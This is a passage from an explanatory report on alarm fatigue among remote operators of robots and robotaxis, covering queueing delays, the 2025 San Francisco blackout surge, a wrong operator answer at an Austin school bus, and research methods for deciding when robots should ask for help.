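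Nurses also know their patients. In the 2015 study, ward nurses typically had two to four patients each, and intensive care nurses had one or two. A nurse may remember that one child needed oxygen an hour ago and that another keeps kicking off a sensor. Such knowledge probably helped the Philadelphia nurses reach the important alarms in under a minute. Waymo's pooled operators may never have dealt with a given car before, so they may lack some of this background.

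Finally, a nurse can silence an alarm or switch off the measurement behind it. One nurse interviewed by Zhu and colleagues had seen others turn off blood-pressure monitoring, so the machine would not sound an alarm however far the pressure fell. But a robot that can't continue without help usually waits for an answer, and if the operator ignores its request, passengers, other drivers and the company will notice the stopped vehicle.

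That makes complete neglect less likely, but an operator can also end a request by approving the robot's plan without studying the scene, which may be the closest equivalent of silencing an alarm. The company's records would show this as an excellent response time, so a study of alarm fatigue among remote operators would have to check whether answers were right as well as how long they took.

### Which findings are likely to transfer

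The distinction between correct alarms and useful ones almost certainly applies to robots too, because it doesn't depend on anything particular to medicine. Waymo's and Cruise's precautionary requests are already examples of it. A robot company should record separately whether each request was correct and whether it needed a person, as Bonafide and colleagues did with alarms.

Alarm load is also likely to be uneven. In San Francisco, one patient set off nearly half of the rhythm alarms the researchers checked. In Philadelphia, another set off 1,430 alarms in five hours, compared with a median of 75 per session. A robot with a loose sensor, or a street corner that confuses the software, could similarly cause a large share of an operator's alarms. Fixing the problems at a few such sources might help more than a small improvement across the fleet.

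Reducing alerts may not speed up robot operators' responses either. The Harlem result comes from a single conference report, but a company that halves its request count should measure how fast and how well operators respond to emergencies before claiming an improvement.

Hospital response times should not transfer to remote robot operators. A nurse's ten-minute response includes time spent walking and caring for other patients, so it doesn't indicate whether an operator will take four seconds or forty. The hospital studies also haven't established that exposure to needless alarms slows responses, so they can't be used to estimate how quickly remote operators would become fatigued.

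It is harder to predict whether operators can recognize important alarms as well as the nurses. That probably depends on how much they know about the robot before they open the request. A company could test this by assigning some operators a fixed group of robots for a whole shift while others keep taking requests from the general pool. If familiarity helps, the first group should respond to emergencies sooner, even if both groups answer routine requests at the same speed.

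## How a busy queue delays answers and can make them less accurate

An operator who takes every request seriously can still answer late because she is busy with earlier ones. If she loses even a little of her spare time, requests can wait much longer. The calculation below uses hypothetical numbers.

### How the wait grows

In queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the operator is a server and the requests are jobs. If she answers requests one at a time, in order of arrival, and takes 30 seconds on average, she can answer at most 120 an hour.

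Let s be the average answer time, λ the number of requests arriving per second, and W the average wait before she starts on a request. The share of her time that she spends answering is ρ = λs. A new request has to wait for all the requests ahead of it. If there are N of those on average, including the one she is working on, the wait is W = Ns. N also equals the arrival rate times the total time a request spends waiting and being answered, so N = λ(W + s). Combining the two gives W = ρ(W + s), and therefore

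W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ).

At 60 requests an hour, the operator is busy half the time and the mean wait is 30 seconds. If requests rise by 80%, to 108 an hour, she is busy 90% of the time and the mean wait is nine times as long, at 270 seconds.

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 10 s | 1% |
| 60 | 50% | 30 s | 7% |
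| 90 | 75% | 90 s | 28% |
| 108 | 90% | 270 s | 60% |
| 114 | 95% | 570 s | 78% |

Requests that arrive at random sometimes come in bunches. At 60 requests an hour, the operator has 30 spare minutes an hour to catch up after a bunch, but at 108 she has only six. At 120 or more, she has no spare time, and the queue tends to keep growing.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that answer times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones, and that no request leaves the queue unanswered. If every answer took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long, at 15 and 135 seconds. Self-clearing requests would shorten the queue if they dropped out before the operator opened them.

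Waymo pools its operators, which greatly shortens the waits when requests happen to arrive close together. If 70 operators, about the number Waymo has on duty, shared 7,560 requests an hour, each would still be busy 90% of the time. But the mean wait would be just over a second, because some operator in the pool would finish an answer about every half second. Waymo's pool could therefore have little spare capacity for a surge, even though its average answer time is a few seconds.

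### When many robots ask at once

A pool's advantage depends on requests being independent, meaning that trouble for one robot doesn't make trouble for another more likely. A power cut, a street festival or a software fault breaks this assumption because many robots have the same problem at once.

Suppose a blackout raises the pool's load from 126 requests a minute to 200. The 70 operators can answer 140, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 13 minutes. If demand then falls back to 126 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 14 requests a minute and takes more than two hours to clear.

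A real backlog might stop growing sooner, because a robot waiting for one answer rarely asks for another. It could also get worse than calculated, because a robot that stops in the road while it waits can block other robots, which may then ask for help too.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's operators faced a surge of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car first sends an operator a request to confirm that it can go. Waymo (2026) described the event in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services in the state.

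Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and operators took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of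 stops, not cars.

Not all of those stops happened at dark signals; some resulted from ordinary congestion or other drivers' behavior. Waymo also noted that, without an expert's review of each stop, it couldn't always tell whether the car had really needed the operator. Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, at most about a quarter of the crossings would have involved one, yet the slow answers were enough to block streets across the city.

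### The emergency calls that waited

The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments. It lists 42 separate reports about self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars that blocked public transit vehicles, one for 41 minutes.

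At 5:14 p.m. a dispatcher sent an ambulance toward Natoma Street, but a disabled Waymo car stopped it. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when help would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a unit on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called the hotline about it and was still on hold ten minutes later.

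Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors in March 2026 that the surge in requests had delayed answers to both the hotline and the cars. The hotline was supposed to be a separate channel for urgent cases, but the same event overloaded both channels.

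Most of the 42 reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. A slowly clearing backlog could explain this timing, but so could people reporting stopped cars late, or cars getting stuck on their way back to the depot. SFMTA warns that its records understate the problem, because staff put their regular duties ahead of paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city found at least four.

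### Overload or a lost connection

The published evidence indicates that the operators were overloaded. Answers slowed as requests increased, and nothing published shows that operators had started ignoring requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars at once. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

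A failed connection could also have left cars waiting. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the cars lost contact with the company when 5G service failed. But a spike in requests could only have come from cars that could still reach Waymo's operators. The lost connections and the spike may have affected cars on different streets, and a weak signal could have slowed each answer.

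The way Waymo handled the queue may also have mattered. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of operators alone would. He noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an operator clears the second car in a line before the first, neither car moves, and she has spent 30 seconds on the answer.

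### Fewer questions and earlier warnings

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request confirmation less often. The company had introduced the requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and it acknowledged after the blackout that they no longer suited the fleet's size. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the reason for the dark signals and lets them cross more of the affected intersections without confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, which should let managers react sooner than they did in December, when almost an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of service.

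In the hypothetical blackout, the queue would stop growing if the cars stopped sending 60 of their 74 extra requests a minute. Keeping up by hiring would take 30 more operators, all available within minutes. Waymo said it had also improved its staffing for surges, but its representatives could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. SFCTA also mentions a new system for prioritizing problems.

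Fewer requests also mean that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. An operator might have told one of those cars to wait because a police officer was directing traffic. Waymo has not published how the cars perform at dark signals under the new setting. The change applies only to power cuts, and the next surge in requests may have another cause. It is unclear whether slow answers from operators contributed to the Presidio jam of July 4, 2026.

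### Rules on response times and staffing

California's utilities commission and Department of Motor Vehicles said they were looking into the blackout, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Neither seems to have published a finding on its cause.

The clearest limit on response times covers the hotline. According to KQED, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, gave companies until July 1, 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call in December waited far longer. The limit doesn't apply to requests from the cars, so a company could meet it by moving staff from those requests to the phones, which would make the cars wait longer.

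No American rule seems to set a maximum time for answering a vehicle's request or a minimum number of operators for a fleet. After the blackout, the Department of Motor Vehicles said it was writing rules to hold remote drivers to high standards of "responsiveness". The same Cyprus Mail article quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, who wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

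China has gone further on staffing. In December 2023, its Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that call for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis. Pony.ai's ratio is one to 20, so authorities may not be applying the guidelines everywhere.

A fixed ratio of cars to operators also doesn't guarantee fast answers. If each answer took 30 seconds, three cars that each asked for help 40 times an hour would keep an operator busy all the time, while 100 cars that each asked once every two hours would take up less than half of her time. A rule that a company must answer, say, 95% of requests within 20 seconds would address the delay directly. It would have to apply during surges as well, because a company could meet the target over a year despite long delays on an evening like December 20.

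San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, wants broader state rules that would require emergency plans matched to the size of each fleet, exercises to test those plans, and data on where and how long cars stop. After the July 4 jam, Mayor Daniel Lurie called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A federal proposal from the same month would set standards meant to keep robotaxis out of first responders' way (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

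### The temptation to answer quickly

A long queue also gives an operator a reason to look less carefully, because hurrying shortens the wait most when the queue is longest. In the single-operator example with 108 requests an hour, cutting the average answer time from 30 seconds to 27 would shorten the mean wait from 270 seconds to about 115. At 60 requests an hour, the same cut would save only about eight seconds of waiting. A manager who tracks the average wait will see it fall, but may not see whether hurrying made the operator miss a hazard, such as a child behind a parked van.

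Robot companies have published nothing on how accuracy changes with queue length. There is much better evidence that people often miss things they rarely find, which is a related problem.

### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

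One reason people missed tools was that they stopped looking too early. When tools were rare, people typically answered "no" in less time than they needed, on average, to find a tool that was there. A quick "no" had nearly always been right before, so they had little reason to slow down.

People also seem to demand stronger evidence before they report something rare. Suppose an operator sees an ambiguous shape that is twice as likely to appear in a picture with a hazard as in one without. If half of the pictures contain a hazard, the chance that this one does is about 67%. If only 1% do, the chance is about 2%. In the second case, she makes fewer mistakes by answering "no", but the mistakes she does make are missed hazards.

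True alerts in the hypothetical fleet are about as rare as targets were in the experiment's rarest condition. If an operator in that fleet opened every alert promptly but missed 30% of the real emergencies, she would find fewer than seven a day instead of the nine calculated earlier.

### Later tests of the effect

Some of the misses may come from pressing the wrong key. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct the answer they had just given, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Their volunteers had apparently pressed the usual key out of habit and realized the mistake a moment later. In *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that many misses remained in harder images even when people could correct themselves. Being able to undo an answer would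 therefore let a remote operator fix some errors, provided the vehicle had not already acted on the answer.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. However, they knew the later session was unusual, and that may also have made them more careful.

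An earlier experiment with radiologists seemed to contradict this. In *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of chest images with a given abnormality from 2% to 28% and found no clear effect. But they measured how well readers could tell abnormal images from normal ones. That ability stays the same if a reader demands stronger evidence before reporting a problem, although she then misses more abnormalities.

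That demand for evidence is hard to shift back. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people more willing to report rare targets, and most of them failed. Short practice periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again. A robot company could give its operators a few minutes of such practice during each shift, using recorded emergencies.

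None of these experiments reproduces an operator's work. The volunteers and radiologists searched still images for something that could be anywhere, while a robot often asks about one object in a live video. Recognizing that object should be easier than finding it, so operators may miss fewer than 30%. They could still tend to expect the usual answer, especially when a type of question nearly always has the same answer.

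### A wrong answer in Austin

A wrong answer to a simple question can lead an automated vehicle to pass a school bus while students are boarding, as happened in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

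At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. It was a clear day. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the operator answered, and nobody crashed.

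The NTSB has established this sequence, including the wrong answer, but has not determined the probable cause. Its account does not cover the operator's workload, how long the operator had been on shift, how many such questions came before, how long the answer took or what the video showed, so there is no basis for attributing the error to fatigue, a long queue or the rarity of active signals.

Waymo could test whether rarity explains the mistake by checking how often "Yes" is the right answer to this question, and whether operators make more errors when it rarely is. If most of the buses in these requests have their signals off, "No" is the usual answer, and operators might give it too readily. The mistake should be less likely if most have their signals on. The wording might also have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals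 are active, and a "No" could answer either.

The January error differs from an earlier software fault that also led Waymo cars to pass school buses. In the fall of 2025, some cars stopped for a bus and then drove on because their software wrongly determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the operator in Michigan gave the wrong answer.

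The update may not have been enough. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has since opened a review of the update because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. The public record doesn't show how many of the later incidents involved an operator's answer. The NTSB is also investigating a March 25 incident in which a Waymo car passed a bus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The agency had opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so it may not explain the operator's answer until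 early 2027.

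## Deciding when a robot should ask for help

A rule in the robot's software determines when the robot is uncertain enough to ask for help. The rule should keep the robot from acting on bad guesses without sending operators more requests than they can handle. Robot companies publish little about their rules, so the methods below come from research laboratories. Most of the tests used simulated or real robot arms, and none followed operators long enough to observe alarm fatigue.

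### How KnowNo turns doubt into a request

A language model can plan a robot's next step from a written instruction, but it can also assign high confidence to a wrong step. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when such a planner should consult a person. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

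The language model lists four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right. KnowNo discards every option below a cutoff. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person for help.

The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases, but nine are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a delivery robot's planner gave the right option these scores in nine past cases: 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.75, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.31 and 0.12. The company wants the right option to survive the cutoff in at least 80% of new cases. With n past cases and a target of 1 − ε, the cutoff is the score in position

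(n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up,

counting from the highest. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth score, 0.31.

The robot now meets a parked van. Its planner gives 0.55 to passing on the left, 0.35 to waiting and very little to anything else. Both options reach the 0.31 cutoff, so the robot asks for help. At a fallen trash can, the planner gives 0.80 to passing on the left and 0.15 to waiting. Only one option reaches the cutoff, so the robot passes without asking. If the company wanted 90% instead of 80%, the cutoff would be the ninth score, 0.12, and the robot would ask about the trash can too.

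The method works because, if the new case resembles the old ones, the score of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. That score falls below the cutoff only if it ranks ninth or tenth, so the method keeps the right option in eight cases out of ten.

### What KnowNo does and does not guarantee

KnowNo guarantees a success rate, under certain assumptions. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on whole tasks, using the lowest score that the right option received at any step, so the rate applies to the complete task. They also made the cutoff slightly more cautious than the basic formula, to be 99% sure that calibrating on their 400 cases would give at least the guaranteed rate.

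The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the past ones, that the planner has a correct description of the scene, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers correctly. In an office kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

Alarm fatigue could undermine the assumption that operators answer correctly. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials. If a bored operator chose the wrong option in one request out of ten, up to about seven more trials in 100 would fail, and the calibration would not show the increase.

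KnowNo can still ask for help often. When a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, it asked in 92% of trials and 58% of steps, while a simpler method asked in every trial. The arm completed 74% of the tasks with help and 38% without, but one operator could hardly serve a large fleet of robots that asked as often as KnowNo did. Under ideal conditions, KnowNo minimizes the average number of options that survive the cutoff, but not necessarily the number of requests. When the planner was GPT-3.5, a weaker language model, KnowNo still met its target in the kitchen scenarios, but requests rose to 86%. Current models are far better than those of 2023 and would probably need less help.

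The requests also don't show how urgent they are. A robot using KnowNo may ask which bowl to put in the microwave, where a wrong answer could start a fire, or on which side of a bowl to place a toy block. In both cases, the robot asks only because the cutoff hasn't left it with exactly one option.

The success rate is also an average over all cases. A 95% rate allows 500 failures in 10,000 cases, and if ten of those cases were emergencies, all ten could be among the failures. A company could calibrate a separate cutoff for emergencies, but by the formula above it would need at least 19 recorded emergencies of the same kind for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target.

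### Budgets for human help

Earlier research had treated human help as a limited resource. In ThriftyDAgger (2021), Ryan Hoque and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had a robot hand control to a person when its situation was unfamiliar or the task seemed likely to fail. The software adjusted its thresholds to keep the number of handovers near a chosen target. Their Fleet-DAgger (2022) used a priority score to decide which of many robots a few people should help. The score could reflect uncertainty, risk or a violated safety constraint. Both methods also used the human corrections to train the robots.

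Unlike KnowNo, a budget directly limits the number of requests. But a budget that suits ordinary days could hold back necessary requests when many robots need help at once.

### Detecting failure while the robot works

A robot may also need help after it has chosen a step, such as when it drops a bowl. Many newer robots use vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A failure detector continuously scores such a robot and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

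FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores how far a robot's observations and planned movements depart from those in successful runs, so it needs no examples of failure. However, *SAFE* (2025) points out that a general-purpose robot often meets new tasks, so an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily a failure.

Gu and colleagues developed SAFE, which uses the policy's own internal signals instead. They trained a small neural network on these signals from successful and failed runs to recognize patterns that accompany failure. They tested it with three policies (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) in simulation and on a real robot arm that attempted 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. Some tasks never appeared in training.

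In such tests, the simulator may stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds. Failed runs are then always the longest, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would appear to detect failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing scores at the same moment in every run of a task.

Gu and colleagues mainly measure the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, known as the area under the curve (AUC). Guessing gives 50%. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, SAFE averaged 78%, compared with 71% for the main FAIL-Detect method, which they had adapted to use the same internal signals. On unfamiliar tasks with the real arm, no detector exceeded 64%.

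*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) presents a newer detector that also uses internal signals but learns when a failure begins. SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including when the robot was still doing well. Ma and colleagues marked the actual onset in a small share of the training runs and used abrupt or frozen movements as rough labels for the rest. They tested the detector only in simulation.

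A company cannot tell from AUC or the other summary scores how many failures it would catch, so the table converts AUC into a hit rate. The conversion assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier threshold example. The table covers unfamiliar tasks and uses the better of each detector's two versions.

| Detector and test | AUC | Estimated share of failures detected if 10% of successful runs cause a false alarm |
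|---|---|---|
| SAFE, average of simulations | 78% | 42% |
| SAFE, real robot arm | 64% | 22% |
| FailureSpot, simulated π0 | 82% | 50% |
| FailureSpot, simulated π0-FAST | 83% | 52% |
| FailureSpot, simulated OpenVLA | 56% | 14% |

The two detectors were tested on different splits of tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. But the estimates suggest that an operator who waited for these detectors' alerts would miss about half or more of the failures, unless the company accepted many more false alarms.

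### How early the warning comes

With the most accurate threshold, FailureSpot raised its alarm before the average time at which failures began. *SAFE* also reports alarms early in failed runs, potentially before the failure. Early alarms could give an operator time to step in, but an average isn't enough to tell how many of them were real predictions. A false alarm at the start of a run that later happened to fail would also look like an early warning.

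A correct early warning can look false because an operator who opens the camera sees a robot working normally. The drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment similarly heard alarms with no visible cause. If the operator dismisses the warning and the robot fails ten seconds later, she may never learn that the warning was correct.

### New surroundings make detectors less reliable

A detector's threshold depends on past runs, like KnowNo's cutoff. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE on robots that faced clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions. Adding altered scenes and instructions to SAFE's training and calibration generally improved its results.

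On a real arm running π0, the failure detectors SAFE and SAFECAST both scored lower than a rule that called every run a failure. The rule's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures detected with the share of alerts that are true, was 0.73. SAFE scored 0.41, and the best version of SAFECAST scored 0.58. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST beat the rule, 0.81 to 0.77, while SAFE scored 0.75.

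The trivial rule did well because failures were so common. Its score implies that about 58% of the π0 runs failed. If only one run in 100 failed, the same rule would score about 0.02. The detectors' scores are also averages over nine thresholds, some of them probably poor choices. The result therefore doesn't justify constant alarms, and a test with so many failures reveals little about a robot that usually succeeds.

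Other detectors measure disagreement. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, compared the movements that several versions of the same policy would generate, and treated large differences as a sign that the robot could not handle the situation. They reported overall accuracy eight percentage points higher than existing methods achieved. That figure doesn't show whether the method detected more failures or raised fewer false alarms, which would affect an operator differently.

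FIPER, an earlier detector from Römer and colleagues, reduces false alarms by raising an alert only if the robot's observations are unusual and its planned actions are uncertain (*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, 2025). Suppose each check alone detects 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 10% of successful runs. If their errors are independent, requiring both cuts false alarms to 1% but detections to 81%. A robot that confidently does the wrong thing in unfamiliar surroundings would trigger only the first check, so the operator would not be alerted.

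### How repeated checks add up

Each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a single check gives a false alarm with probability f, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The real-arm tasks in *SAFE* lasted 200 to 500 time steps. If f is 0.1% and errors are independent, a run of 400 checks in which nothing goes wrong would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The real chance would be lower, because consecutive checks use nearly the same images and tend to make the same errors. Even so, an error rate of 0.1% per check is a poor measure of how often an operator will be interrupted.

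Researchers can instead calibrate on the highest score in each run. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), researchers set the threshold for each task at the highest score from 19 successful runs. A new successful run has a one-in-20 chance of containing the highest score of all 20 runs, so the expected false-alarm rate is 5% per run, however many checks the run includes. In the test, a successful run counted as a false alarm if its score exceeded the threshold even once.

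SAFE and FIPER use a similar method with a threshold that changes during the run, because normal scores do too. The limit on false alarms holds only if the new runs resemble the old ones. SAFE's false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen rate in two of its five sets of tests and exceeded it in the other three, probably because the unfamiliar tasks produced different scores.

A limit per run can still allow many interruptions. If 70 robots each did 30 tasks a day, a 5% false-alarm rate per task would produce about 105 false alarms a day. A delivery robot that drives all day has no obvious runs, so its engineers would have to choose how long a run is. If they calibrated on half-hour stretches instead of hour-long ones at the same 5% rate, they would allow roughly twice as many false alarms a day.

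### Waiting for a problem to clear

Some problems disappear if the robot waits. Ma and colleagues had to label runs in which a simulated robot went off course, recovered and finished its task. Gu and colleagues found it hard to mark when a failure began if a robot froze, because the robot might start moving again or stay stuck.

Suppose a fleet sends 100 blocked-lane requests a day, and 70 of the blockages clear within 20 seconds. If the robots waited 20 seconds before asking, operators would get only 30 requests, but each would arrive 20 seconds later. That delay is worth accepting for a double-parked van. Hospital alarm delays work in much the same way.

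After a collision, delaying the alert could do serious harm, and requiring the abnormal signal to persist could suppress the alert completely. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, warn that adjusting how long an alarm must persist may suppress true alarms that occur only once. The jolt from hitting a child might last half a second, so software that required five seconds of abnormal motion would treat it as a problem that had cleared.

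Smoothing has a similar effect. A common method computes each new value as 80% of the previous smoothed value plus 20% of the current score. A score that jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there takes five steps to reach 0.67, while a one-step spike never gets above 0.2. FailureSpot smooths some of its training signals this way but also adds the unsmoothed values, so a brief spike still counts.

The length of the delay should therefore depend on what the robot has detected. An alert about a blocked lane can wait until the robot has tried to solve the problem, but a possible impact should trigger an alert at once, and that alert should stay active even after the sensor returns to normal. Delaying an alert also loses the extra time that Waymo and Cruise sought by having their cars ask for help early.

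### Telling the fleet about a common cause

When many robots have the same problem, a company can reduce requests for help by sending all of them information about the cause, as Waymo now can during a blackout.

An unrelated problem may be mistaken for an effect of the common cause. Suppose 200 robots stop during a blackout, one of them because a person has fallen in front of it. If the software holds back every report of a stopped robot in the area, it also holds back the report from that robot. The software should use shared context only for the question it was meant to answer. A robot with information about the blackout may no longer need to ask about the dark light, but the blackout shouldn't affect its alerts about people, impacts or smoke.

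Gupta and colleagues write that parts of a single robot that do the same job often fail in similar ways, so software can monitor them as a group and raise fewer alerts. They warn that grouping parts that affect one another, such as the wrist and elbow, loses information.

If a manager marks the wrong district as blacked out, or forgets to remove the mark when the power returns, the shared context will give every robot there a false assumption. An automatic expiry time would limit the damage. A blackout also makes calibration less reliable, because a cutoff based on ordinary evenings may be wrong on streets with no lights. Robots may therefore be worst at judging their own uncertainty during a blackout, when operators most need fewer questions.

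### Learning from dismissed alerts

Gupta and colleagues describe a system that first shows the operator every alert, then learns from dismissals which ones the operator considers useless and suppresses them. In 2018 they wrote that researchers had explored this idea in computer security but had not seriously applied it to robots.

A fatigued operator may dismiss an alert without checking whether something is wrong. Software that learns from dismissals could then start suppressing similar alerts, including ones about real problems. Operators wouldn't see those alerts, so they couldn't correct the mistake.

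The base rate makes this worse, because more than 99% of emergency alerts in the hypothetical fleet are false. A simple program that suppressed any type of alert that operators dismissed 99% of the time would have learned their behavior correctly, but it would suppress every emergency alert, including the 9.5 true ones a day.

A safer system would learn from what happened after each alert, not just from whether an operator dismissed it. It would also show operators a random sample of the alerts it would otherwise suppress. If the fleet's software suppressed all but a random 5% of emergency alerts, operators would see an alert for a real emergency about every two days. Careful operators would soon discover the error, but by then the software would have hidden about 18 emergencies.

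Checking in advance takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 alerts of a certain type is an emergency, a company would need to properly investigate about 30,000 alerts of that type and find no emergencies. That may be feasible for questions about a dirty back seat, which operators answer constantly. For possible collisions, a company would do better to improve the sensor than to learn from dismissals.

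### When the robot does not know it needs help

All of these methods depend on the software detecting its own problems. Software can calculate low uncertainty for a wrong decision, so a rule based on uncertainty might not have prevented the software fault that led Waymo cars to pass school buses in 2025.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied how people decide to step in when a robot hasn't asked for help, in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Their 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could redirect it once in each. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

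In three of the four tunnels, the robot eventually got stuck. Novices usually stepped in early, while more experienced people gave the robot more time to recover. Waiting seems to have helped. Across all four tunnels, the robot covered more ground after help from experienced or intermediate participants than it did alone, while help from novices made no clear difference.

In the remaining tunnel, the robot kept moving but took a long route through an area it had already explored, although a shorter, unexplored route was available. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. People and software can easily recognize when a robot is stuck, but it is harder to spot a robot that is busy doing the wrong thing, and that behavior may not trigger a request for help.

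Operators can also make things worse by stepping in. In the same tunnel, the robot covered more ground when left alone than after people intervened. Novices were about as confident as the experts, so confidence was a poor guide to who should intervene.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, although the more experienced ones were more inclined to help unasked. Jiang and colleagues conclude that remote supervision needs both requests from the robot and unprompted help from operators. Their evidence is limited because only five participants were experienced. The analysis also seems to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, which can make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

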